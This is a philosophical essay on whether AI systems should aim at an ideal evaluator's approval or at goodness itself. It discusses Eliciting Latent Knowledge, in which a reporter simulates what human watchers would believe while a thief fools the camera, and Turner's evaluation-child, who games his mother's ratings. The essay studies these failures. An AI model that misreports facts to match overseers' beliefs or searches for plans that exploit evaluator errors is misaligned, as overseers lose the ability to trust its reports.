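These cases show that the desire is sometimes useful, but a fetish can be useful too. David Copp replies to Smith that a good person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her friends. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, answers that a man with an erotic interest in his shoe collection is still a shoe fetishist even if he also cares about other things. Zhang adopts R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as an investment of interest in something that doesn't merit it. On that definition, the dispute is about whether rightness itself merits any interest.

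Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, gives a reason to think it does not. A thing is tall if it has enough height, but tallness doesn't have a height. Similarly, an act is right if the moral reasons for it are strong enough, and its rightness is only a measure of those reasons. A person who wants rightness for itself therefore wants a measure of the moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves.

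The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Someone who asks a shop for a ladder tall enough to reach the roof does so because she doesn't yet know which ladder she needs, not because she cares about tallness itself. Carbonell describes a voter in much the same position. She doesn't know whether raising the minimum wage would be right, because economists who care about the poor disagree, and she reads and deliberates because she wants to vote for whatever is right. Her motive would start to look like a fetish if she learned what the policy does to poor people and still cared only about whether it counted as right.

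### Which desire a modeller of the ideal evaluator has

A system that models an ideal evaluator appears to have a de dicto desire, since it wants to do whatever the evaluator would approve of and then works out what that is. But the description it uses is "approved", not "right". Alicia uses both descriptions and wants approval because she wants to do what is right, whereas a Brandi-like system uses only "approved". Howard mentions Lois Lane, who may want to kiss Superman but not Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Similarly, if the constitution reading is true, ideal approval is rightness, but a system could still want that approval without wanting to do what is right as such.

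The closest human parallel may be Haley in Bosco (2025), *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy, and because she isn't an expert, she follows the advice of dietitians and doctors. Bosco argues that nobody would call this vicious. It can even be safer than caring directly about the features that make food healthy, because those features depend on circumstances. Leafy vegetables rich in vitamin K are good for most people, but a patient on warfarin who suddenly eats much more of them can weaken the drug's effect. Haley's deference seems sensible because she wants to be healthy and believes that the experts know how. If she only wanted a compliment from her dietitian, she would be much more like Brandi.

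Howard argues that there is a third way to want what is right. Suppose that pineapple and hibiscus sauce make a burger a Big Kahuna. Jules tries one and starts to crave any burger with those two ingredients. He doesn't want one particular burger, and he needn't think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna. Similarly, someone can want to do any act with the features that make acts right, without thinking of such acts as right. This describes a value-tracker well.

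The question raised by Enoch's watch determines whether Howard's definition also fits a system that wants ideal approval for its own sake. If the approval is what makes acts right, the system wants them for the feature that makes them right, and it meets the definition. If the evaluator only detects a rightness that comes from things like relieving pain, the system wants the acts for some other feature and does not meet it. Brandi does not meet the definition in either case, because she wants approval only as a means to being liked, and Howard excludes desires that merely serve other desires.

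### Credit and conduct

Much of the recent debate is about which motive deserves moral credit. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that the de re answer has lately replaced the de dicto one, partly because of Smith's charge. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, argues that the two motives cannot both earn credit, using the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he believes that helping him is wrong. If wanting to do what is right is enough to earn esteem, then people who act on an honest moral mistake are not to blame, since they too were trying to do right. Arpaly thinks that moral mistakes must then work like factual ones. A woman who gives someone poison, honestly mistaking it for vitamins, is not to blame, but she earns no esteem if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison. By the same rule, Huck earns none, because he thinks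 he is doing wrong. But if people earn esteem by caring about the things that make an act right, such as Jim's humanity, Huck deserves it.

Arpaly's test for telling the motives apart is about conduct, which matters to developers even though they don't have to decide whether a chatbot deserves esteem. Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey have always acted well. Then a clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it. Deirdre still refuses, and says that if this is wrong, she doesn't want to be right. An Alicia-like chatbot would act like Diana, while a value-tracker that cared directly about its users would act like Deirdre. So a user with a bad but persuasive argument could talk the Alicia-like chatbot into doing harm.

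Diana's openness to argument can be useful, however. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, asks what leads good people to re-examine even their most basic moral beliefs, as Smith's voter did. Aboodi answers that they want to act on the moral truth, whatever it turns out to be. A person who cared directly about property rights, and had no wish to do right as such, would have little reason to ask whether those rights matter as much as she thinks. Likewise, an AI system that cared directly about people and nothing else would have little reason to ask whether it should also care about hens.

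Bosco describes James Dreier's suggestion for combining the two motives. In Dreier's model, a good person has a second-order desire to desire what is right. When such a person concludes that hens matter, this desire produces a direct concern for hens, which then no longer depends on it. An AI system built this way could learn from an ideal evaluator's verdicts and come to care about what the evaluator cares about. If a clever user then argued that hens don't matter after all, the system would still care about them, at least for a while. Carbonell thinks such a delay can be good in people, because deep commitments ought to be hard to give up.

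## Judging a life one has not lived: ideal evaluators who disagree or give no verdict

Alicia and Brandi can act on a saint's approval only if the saint has a view, and they have to decide which saint to please if two disagree. The argument about AI has the same two problems. Under Premise 2, the system always chooses the option with the highest ideal approval (A*). No system can do that if an ideal evaluator would reach no verdict. If two ideal evaluators would reach different verdicts, there is no single highest approval to aim at.

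Suppose Miriam is seventeen and has grown up in an Amish farming community that keeps apart from modern society. She uses a library computer to ask a chatbot whether to be baptised into her church or leave and train as a nurse. The chatbot tries to give the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve.

### What it is like not to know

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) criticised theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. This improved version of the person is often called an ideal advisor. Miriam's advisor has to know what both lives would be like. Sobel argues that a description of some lives is not enough, and that the advisor must have lived them. But living one life can make it impossible to experience another as it would otherwise have been. Sobel gives the example of the Amish. Part of what it is like to live a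 sheltered life is not knowing what the alternatives are like, so an advisor who arrives at the farm remembering concerts and hospital wards learns only what it is like to give them up.

Sobel considers two ways to give the advisor the experience. On the serial model, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Stephen Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, points out that if many of the lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock the advisor only in the first of them. (He is not the Campbell who defends a benevolent observer.) Sobel later used the example of first kisses, since someone who has already had several kisses cannot find out what another would have been like as the first.

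On the amnesia model, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, which makes each life authentic, and recovers all the memories at the end. crazy88, co-author of an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out Sobel's objections to this last step. Suddenly remembering a life, along with a hundred others, may be so unlike living it that the advisor cannot judge it properly. The process might also drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that it doesn't, but anyone who could go through it unharmed may be too different from Miriam to speak for her.

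Stephen Campbell thinks the amnesia model can work if the advisor has the more modest job of reporting how satisfying each life felt. The advisor wakes from each life as if from a vivid dream, compares the lives in pairs, and repeats any life as often as necessary. Campbell admits that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight and a philanthropist's delight at the same moment, but he replies that people compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream even though nobody can taste the two separately at the same moment. This is a good reply about satisfaction, but it does not extend to everything an ideal evaluator must judge, because, as Campbell says, a person's most satisfying life might be one in which he becomes a serial killer. Miriam's evaluator has to weigh satisfaction against faith, family and the patients she might help, and experiencing the lives does not by itself settle how much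 each should count.

Firth's ideal observer has a problem similar to that of an improved Miriam, because it must imagine every life as vividly as if perceiving it while also knowing everything that the life leaves out. Kawall's point that we can predict a bat's reactions without echolocating doesn't solve this problem. It shows how a system could know a verdict without sharing the evaluator's standpoint, but only if the evaluator reaches a verdict, and Firth's observer may not.

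If the evaluator would reach no verdict, a chatbot that aims at ideal approval has nothing to aim at. It may not detect this, and will still estimate approval for each answer from whatever its training data contained about farms and nursing schools. A value-tracker would look for evidence about the lives themselves. It might find that some communities shun people who leave after baptism but not those who leave before, which makes waiting the safer choice. It might also judge each life by how a person feels about it while leading it, as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* proposes. That standard does not require anyone to hold both lives in mind. The value-tracker may still be unable to say which life is better, but its uncertainty would be about what is good for Miriam.

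### When information changes the judge

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all of a person's possible lives. She argues that acquiring so much information may change who is judging. Norlin (1995), in a review, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand the discomfort this causes. She may lack this empathy herself, and may then have no interest in what the empathetic advisor wants. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. That self's wish for a harder problem is very little indication of what would be good for the labourer.

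Rosati is not sure how much this proves. According to Shemmer, she allows that the advisor could keep its authority even if it is no longer quite the same person as Miriam, so long as it addresses the concerns that made Miriam seek a wider view. The objection also matters less for an impartial evaluator, since nobody expects that evaluator to be the same person as Miriam.

Her other argument does apply to an impartial evaluator. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have, whereas choosing between peach and liquorice ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. As Norlin summarizes the argument, an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would be such a chameleon that no independent personality would be left to prefer either. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's similar remark that the limitations removed by full information "play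 a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. That seems right, but a defender of premise 2 still needs an advisor who has preferences.

We could give the evaluator a personality of its own, but then we have to choose one. The philosopher David Velleman, whom Stephen Campbell quotes, observes that people would have to change a great deal to know everything, and that many different changes would make this possible. Each might leave the person with different desires.

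### Two ideal evaluators who disagree

In a related objection to Firth, Richard Brandt argued that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. The conditions don't determine how strongly an observer responds to loyalty compared with independence, so one might approve of Miriam's baptism while the other disapproves. Shemmer describes a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. If this can happen, one fully informed Miriam could convert and another not, without either making a mistake.

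Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, makes this point against the view that emotional responses make things right or wrong. Human psychology could have been different, and Koons quotes David Lewis's worry that, even under ideal conditions, people might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". A defender can reply that only people's actual responses count, but that doesn't help if those responses differ from person to person.

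Firth's definition gives no verdict when ideal observers disagree in this way, because it requires *any* ideal observer to react in the same way. If one observer approves of the baptism and another disapproves, it is neither right nor wrong. Firth wanted an absolutist theory, which, as Michael Campbell explains, meant one whose ethical terms do not change their meaning with the speaker. A relativist version gives that up. When Miriam's grandmother calls the baptism right, she means roughly that an ideal observer with the grandmother's basic attitudes would approve of it. A librarian who calls it wrong is referring to a different observer, so both can be correct. The relativist version therefore gives verdicts, but the two women no longer contradict each other, although they would think they did.

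A chatbot that aims at ideal approval then has several targets. Averaging the evaluators' scores requires knowing how to convert one evaluator's points into another's, and we can't work that out from the fact that they are informed and impartial. Suppose one evaluator prefers baptism by four points and the other prefers nursing by three. The average favours baptism if their points are worth the same, but nursing if each of the second evaluator's points is worth two of the first's.

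Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, faces this problem for humanity as a whole. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that a very capable AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly, but only where most of them would want the same thing. Nearly all of them might object to being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI might have no instruction on a question like Miriam's except to leave the choice to her.

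The essay by crazy88 considers another method, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version has to live all the lives, so none needs amnesia. But no member can compare its life with every other, and if most of the possible lives lead to insanity, most members of a randomly picked parliament may be insane. Yudkowsky answers in a comment on the essay that there are never too many voices, only as many as the hardware can model. This is reasonable if the parliament is a way to find out roughly what is good for someone, which is how the essay presents it. It is less helpful to the argument about AI, because a different choice of members or voting rules could produce a different A*.

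Whether a value-tracker does better than the chatbot depends on why the evaluators disagree. On the detection reading, at least one of them is wrong, so Firth's traits do not guarantee correct verdicts and premise 1 is false of that evaluator. The value-tracker can ignore the disagreement and attend to whatever the mistaken evaluator missed. But if the relativist is right, the value-tracker, like the chatbot, has to be told whose good to track, and it does no better.

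### The cinema times

Even a single evaluator with a clear verdict can give a system the wrong target. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, argued that John Rawls's definition of "good" and some ideal observer theories make the same mistake. They define something by what would happen under certain conditions, without accounting for how those conditions would change the case.

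crazy88's example is a woman who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self has no desire to look anything up, because she already knows. A theory that equates a person's good with what she would want if fully informed therefore implies that looking up the time does her no good. An assistant that aimed at the desires of her ideal self would not bother to show her the listings. A value-tracker would show them because she doesn't know the time.

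The usual repair, from Peter Railton, is to ask what the ideal self would want the actual self to want. The fully informed woman surely wants her ignorant counterpart to check the listings. Shemmer asks what standard she would use in giving this advice. If she wanted a life of leisure for herself and hard work for her counterpart, that would suggest that she was perverse, not that hard work was good for the counterpart. We could require her to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and "what is good for someone" is what the theory was meant to define. Sobel has another worry, which crazy88 also discusses. After experiencing the best of all possible lives, the ideal self might see the actual self's life as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and decide that the actual self would be better off dead. A system that deferred to this verdict would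 be pursuing a definite but terrible target.

An impartial evaluator avoids the trouble with the cinema, because it judges the woman's act and not what it would do in her place. But it can still go wrong by knowing too much. In a case much like one used by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs. One is sure to bring partial relief. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. An omniscient evaluator knows which drug is the cure, and if it approves only of the best act, it approves only of giving that drug. A system that maximises its chance of approval will therefore pick one of the two risky drugs, with an even chance of killing the patient, whereas a sensible value-tracker gives the safe one. An evaluator that scored the drugs might avoid this. With scores of 10 for the cure, 6 for partial relief and 0 for death,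 each risky drug has an expected score of 5, so the system gives the safe drug. A more general solution is to ask the evaluator to judge the doctor's choice by what the doctor knew.

### Whether goodness is missing in the same places

A defender of the argument can reply that goodness may be indeterminate wherever ideal evaluators disagree or give no verdict. Perhaps neither of Miriam's lives is better than the other. A good theory of value might leave some lives unranked, just as a good theory of baldness leaves some cases undecided. If the gaps in G and the gaps in A* coincide, the evaluator is right to give no verdict, and a value-tracker has no target that the chatbot lacks.

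The match is automatic on the constitution reading, because there is no goodness without the approval, but it needs an argument on the detection reading, and some cases look unpromising. Miriam's life on the farm would plainly be worse with twenty years of untreated toothache added, even if nobody could fully experience both versions without spoiling one of them. The defender could plausibly answer that an evaluator need not live either life to see this, but that answer gives up the demand for complete experience that created many of the gaps.

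The reply also fails if full information is impossible, not just hard to imagine. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, any claim about what an impossible being would do is trivially true, so an impossible evaluator would both approve and disapprove of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. But whether the combination is good for the man is determinate, since he might bleed to death. The defender would do better to accept a less informed evaluator, such as one who knows everything a person can know, which Norlin suggests Rosati might allow. There would be many such evaluators, and one option could count as better than another when all of them prefer it. Where they disagree, neither option is better. This reply does not help with the drugs and the cinema times, because there the evaluator gives a verdict that differs from what is determinately good.

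The gaps in the evaluator's verdicts and the gaps in the ranking of lives by goodness would also have to be of the same kind. If Miriam's two lives were exactly equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a free bus pass at the nursing school, would make it better than the other. If they are unranked, they stay unranked even with the bus pass. A system that gives every answer a single score cannot represent this, because either one life already scores higher or the bus pass breaks the tie. Stephen Campbell's scoring method can likewise produce a ranking where the advisor had none. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one for each that is too close to call. If X and Y are too close to call, as are Y and Z, but X beats Z, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. X now ranks above Y, although the advisor found them too close to call. Campbell can defend this because he assumes there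 is a fact about which life is more satisfying. If there is no fact about which life is better, scoring lives this way would invent a ranking, whether the scores were labelled approval or goodness.

Miriam's chatbot still has to reply to her. Evaluators who disagree about baptism might all approve of telling her what each choice would rule out and letting her take her time. If a value-tracker would do the same, the two systems can give her the same advice even though neither has an answer to her question.

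## The diamond in the vault: an evaluator who can be mistaken

There may be no right answer about whether Miriam should be baptised, but there is one about whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, even though someone watching it on camera can get it wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around this kind of mistake in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. It is a favourable test for the argument about ideal evaluators because the evaluator's error is purely factual, so information ought to correct it.

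An AI system guards the diamond in a building full of sensors, locks and traps. People watch the room through a camera, but many of the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow. The system's camera predictor uses the footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, a reward model learns from their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks perfect, so a plan that lets him do this gets a high rating.

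To predict that footage correctly, the camera predictor must represent the fact that the lens will show a photograph. People would rate the plan lower if they knew this. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which takes the camera predictor's internal calculations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, but they also need it to answer truthfully when people don't.

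They might get either of two reporters. The direct translator finds whatever in the camera predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and reports it in words. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that. The simulator is an evaluator-modeller, while the translator corresponds to a value-tracker, except that it tracks a fact instead of a value.

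### Ten thousand correct answers

Suppose the developers collect 10,000 cases in which a clumsy system runs the vault and anyone can see what happens. The diamond stays put in 9,000 of them, and a thief takes it in the other 1,000. The translator answers all 10,000 correctly because it reports where the diamond is. The simulator also answers them all correctly, because it reports what the people labeling the cases would believe from the footage, and in these cases they would be right.

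In the next case, the thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room, and leaves with the diamond. The translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Nobody watching can tell which is right, and if the developers add the case to the training data, they will label it yes. The translator then has one error in 10,001 and the simulator still has none, so the new case makes training favour the wrong reporter.

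Another million cases in full view would leave both reporters with no errors. More careful labelling would help, but even perfect labels would only produce a tie between them. Someone who mislabels one case in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of labelling 10,000 cases without a mistake. Christiano and colleagues think that enough care might reduce the error rate to one in a billion, partly by using AI critics to point out how a label could be wrong. The chance of any mistake in 10,000 labels would then be about one in 100,000.

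*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It calls the bad reporter an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce one. For example, an engineer might label ordinary code perfectly but miss a subtle bug that someone hid on purpose. The second result assumes that the training procedure does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well. Developers could therefore avoid this result with a procedure that favours the translator for some reason other than its score.

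### Which reporter is simpler

Simplicity seems to favor the translator. The simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the camera predictor's concepts to human ones. If the model of a person takes a million numbers to write down and the dictionary takes 100,000, a penalty for complexity selects the translator.

But the dictionary can grow while the person stays the same. A larger camera predictor might represent the room as atoms or physical fields, and the dictionary would have to specify which arrangements of them count as a diamond. If that takes ten million numbers, the same penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. People who saw only rough counts of live cells could know an object as "something that moves diagonally".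 The translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, so its dictionary grows with the pattern, while the person's rule hardly changes. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic, and that the physical world is only finitely complex. Still, the simulator could have a further advantage, because a good camera predictor already needs a model of the people who walk past the camera, and the simulator might reuse it.

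The Alignment Research Center, for which Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for remedies early in 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describe one by Sam Marks, who proposed penalising a reporter if its answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose that the thief's screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each new attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of a fast camera. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, so the translator describes them in nearly the same way. The simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe.

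To apply the penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, how much the camera predictor's internal state has changed, can fail if the predictor stores its picture of the room as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is on the pedestal" barely changes the list, even though it represents a large change in the room. A faithful translator would have to change its answer from yes to no in response to this small edit, so the penalty could favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of a small change that avoided such problems.

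### Whether the simulator is a flatterer

A reporter can give all the same answers as the human simulator without any wish to please its audience. Suppose it is trying to answer correctly but has never learned to read the camera predictor's calculations. It looks at the footage, reasons much as a person would, and says that the diamond is safe. If reporters usually fail this way, developers need one that uses the information in the camera predictor's calculations, and giving it a better motive would not help.

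Christiano and colleagues define the simulator by its calculation rather than its goals, so their definition is compatible with this view. The test that separated Alicia from Brandi can also separate the two reporters. Suppose both learn that the people watching wrongly believe the diamond on the pedestal is always a hologram. When asked whether the diamond is there, a reporter that models the watchers changes its answer to no, while one that reasons for itself still answers yes.

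The objection is most convincing when the labels are perfect. If a tired labeller makes more mistakes after midnight, a reporter that models the labeller can learn to predict those mistakes, which gives it the same advantage that the predictor of medical ratings had over the value-tracker.

With perfect labels, though, the objection supports the argument about ideal evaluators. If the bad reporter goes wrong only because it reasons from too little information, then a simulator of a better-informed person should make fewer mistakes, and a simulator of a fully informed person might make none.

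### Giving the watcher more to go on

An obvious first step is to give the watcher more time and better sensors. A watcher with an hour and twelve cameras, some pointed at the others, would probably notice the screen, and a reporter trained on this watcher's labels would have to detect it too. However, a sufficiently capable system could find a plan that fools all twelve cameras, and Christiano and colleagues dislike an arrangement in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

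The developers could instead ask a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the watchers, and write the labels herself. Suppose she knows a hundred ways to hack the camera and uses one that a watcher doesn't think to check. The watcher sees nothing wrong, so a simulator of that watcher makes mistakes in training that the translator does not. But a simulator of a watcher who checks all hundred ways also makes no mistakes in training. That simulator will still fail if the system discovers an attack that no human could have thought of, such as using unfamiliar physics to corrupt a memory chip.

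AI assistants could then teach people the physics. Even if the assistants are honest, people may not keep up, because a network can need much less training to predict something than to explain it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may need far less training than one that biologists can also use to learn why proteins fold that way.

As a last step, people could adopt the camera predictor's picture of the world. They would then have all its information, but might recognise nothing in it as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code that runs our universe and a computer powerful enough to run it. People could predict every frame of the footage and still not know which part of the code was the diamond. They might work it out within a few years, but until then even a fully informed watcher could not say whether the diamond was in the vault.

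No evaluator in such a position has ever written a label, so developers need another way to aim at one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried describing the evaluator to the model. They trained a small language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. This reward varied in size, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. False agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions.

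This is encouraging, but three of the nine training runs failed to reduce false agreement. The test was also easier than it sounds. A correct rejection always scored 1 point, while agreeing with a wrong answer scored between 0.5 and 1.5, so honesty already scored higher with the less suggestible evaluators, and the model had to extend a pattern it had partly seen. People also already know how to add, but nobody could describe a watcher who understands physics that no human has discovered, except by calling her "fully informed" and hoping the model works out what she would know.

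### Whether an informed simulator contains the translator

One could argue that a simulator that did model such a watcher would have to translate all the information in the camera predictor into human terms, and so would contain the direct translator. Suppose the diamond is on the pedestal whenever the 38th and 187th quantities in the camera predictor's calculations are equal. Telling the watcher that they differ would not help her. To predict what she would say if informed, the simulator must work out that the diamond has gone, which is what the direct translator does. Simulating her then adds nothing, because a sensible person who knows the diamond has gone will say so.

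The argument requires the simulator to translate only the information in the camera predictor that bears on questions people can ask, not everything in it. Christiano and colleagues require no more of the direct translator. The predictor may represent things that no human concept covers, but answering a question about the diamond does not depend on them.

The simulator might also predict the watcher's answer without translating anything. But she answers yes exactly when the diamond is there, so any method that reliably predicts her answer, including in cases of tampering, is also a reliable way to find out whether the diamond is there. If the method works only on cases like those in training, the developers still have no reliable way to find out in other cases.

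Friedl and colleagues provide some formal support. They call an answer honest if it is the system's own best guess, and prove that a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Their result about perfect training labels holds only if the evaluator errs somewhere outside training, because simulating an evaluator who never errs does no harm. But they assume that the system and its developers already describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the problem of finding the diamond in the code.

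A reporter can also contain a translator and still answer wrongly. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly might stop once it could show that either the diamond will be safe or the watcher will think so. It can show that the watcher will think so before the thief decides whether to steal, so it says that the diamond is safe. This shortcut would be harmless with a fully informed watcher, who would think the diamond safe only when it was, but it is dangerous with real watchers. Developers might be able to extract the translator and discard the shortcut, but Christiano and colleagues thought this approach to fixing bad reporters had less than even odds of working.

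So the claim is true of a simulator that successfully models a fully informed person, at least for factual questions that people can ask. On those questions, it makes no practical difference whether the system models the ideal evaluator or reports the facts. But this does not give developers an easier way to get a truthful reporter, because the informed simulator also has to do the translation, which was the hard part.

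### What the camera predictor need not know

Suppose the vault saves the diamond by dropping a steel door on the thief's legs. A fully informed watcher knows that the diamond is safe and that both his legs are broken. She may think the injury was justified to save the diamond. Another watcher with the same information may think it monstrous, and more footage will not settle their disagreement.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave such questions out. They want the reporter to answer plain questions about the world, and asking how good an action's consequences are falls far outside that aim. One of their informal signs that a system knows a fact is that the fact has observable effects and helps the system do well in training. A camera predictor learns about diamonds and broken legs because both affect what the camera shows. Whether a diamond is worth a pair of legs has no obvious effect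 on the footage, except through what people think about it. On that question, a direct translator might therefore find only people's opinions to translate in the camera predictor. The farmer's evaluator had a similar gap, since it knew exactly how caged hens suffer and still preferred the cages.

Harris and colleagues ran a second experiment that bears more directly on values. They trained a model on political writing in four slanted styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each with its own label, and then asked for writing under a new label, "unbiased". Another model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before any slanted training. Describing a better evaluator thus partly restored a standard the model could already meet, but the experiment does not show whether that standard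 was the right one.

Christiano and colleagues propose that AI should keep people safe while they grow wiser, and leave questions of value to them. A person would choose which of her possible selves tomorrow she most trusts to decide, perhaps preferring one who has had dinner to one who has missed a meal. That self would choose the next, and so on, until a much wiser successor judged what the AI should do. This replaces a list of ideal traits with a process that might produce an ideal evaluator, but the process can go wrong without anyone noticing. In one of their examples, a brilliantly designed ten-second advertisement leads a woman to devote her life to paperclips five years later, and she sees nothing wrong along the way.

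As a safeguard, they suggest comparing her with the selves who would have seen other advertisements, nearly all of whom think a future devoted to paperclips is pretty bad. But majorities can be wrong too. If most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, most of her possible selves would be mad, and the sane ones would look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. That seems sensible for air, but it is less clear which conditions suit a person deciding whether a diamond is worth a thief's legs, since the conditions people are used to have produced both watchers.

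## Two children: caring about good behaviour or about a mother's verdict on it

The reporters in the vault only answer questions. A system that also chooses plans can do more harm with an evaluator's mistakes because it can search for them. In two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that any system that aims for a high evaluation has a reason to search for such mistakes.

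Turner imagines a mother whose son has been wasting his time at school and getting into trouble. She can decide what he will care about from now on. She could turn him into value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or into evaluation-child, who cares above all about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

Both children behave better at first. Evaluation-child plans each day using a mental model of his mother. He uses it to predict what would happen under each plan and to give the plan one mark for hard work and another for good behaviour. He then carries out the plan with the highest total. Value-child thinks about the plan itself and drops it if he would not be working hard.

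### The gym teacher and the blackboard

As evaluation-child gets cleverer, his model of his mother becomes detailed enough to include her crush on his gym teacher, which makes her rate plans a little too highly if they keep him near the gym. He starts to spend less time on his work and more time near the gym. Later, he studies how the model produces its marks and finds that most plans get an 8 or a 9, but covering a blackboard with certain strange scribbles and tilting his head at the right angle gets 10 million. He wants the highest mark, so he draws the scribbles. Value-child could think of the same plan, but it doesn't interest him because it involves no hard work.

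The danger grows with the number of plans the child can consider. A child who can only turn left or right has few ways to mislead anyone. Turner thinks a system free to write three paragraphs of English already has enough options to find seriously misleading ones.

Turner's complaint is about what the child wants, not how his mother should raise him. She can reward hard work with sweets and praise, and if all goes well he will come to care about the work. Similarly, developers can train a model on ratings without producing a model that wants ratings. The complaint also doesn't apply to people who merely rate their options before choosing. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants an enjoyable day. He would resemble evaluation-child only if his sole aim were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

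### Judges who need not exist

The scribbles affect the boy's mental model of his mother, so it doesn't matter whether she ever sees the blackboard. Turner therefore extends the argument to hypothetical judges. A system could choose plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after thinking for a while, and it would still look for plans he would overrate even though he is dead. In another of Turner's cases, enhanced humans spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce before they score it. Turner expects that some possible plan would impair the judges' minds as they studied it, so that they would stop early and write down an enormous number.

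If Turner is right, the argument counts against many proposals called indirect normativity. Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers would describe a procedure for finding it out and have an AI act on the result. A well-known example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would consult an idealized humanity and might have left Miriam's choice to her.

Turner objects to the versions in which the AI wants its plans to score well with this idealized humanity. A different version escapes the objection. In that one, the AI somehow computes which program a wise and altruistic humanity would recommend, runs the program, and switches itself off. It never submits plans for a mark, so it has no reason to look for plans that earn an undeserved one. (Turner gives this version almost no chance of working in time.)

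One critic doubted that the two versions are so different, because the idealized humanity could give full marks to the plan "run the program we would recommend, then switch off" and zero to every other plan, checking only whether the text matched. An AI that wanted high marks from these judges would then do what the acceptable AI does. Turner tentatively replied that the judges would probably have to understand a plan to be sure which program it ran, and that writing a dangerous program in another language could disguise it. This is a fair worry about judges who can misread a plan, but an ideal evaluator would read it correctly.

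### Three things the boy could want

The exchange suggests that evaluation-child's desire needs to be described more exactly. In the story he wants his model of his mother to return a high number, so his target is estimated approval, Â. Another boy might want the verdict that an ideal mother would give, A*. He also has to consult a model, since he has nothing else to go on, but he uses it to estimate A*. Value-child's target is good behaviour itself, which corresponds to G.

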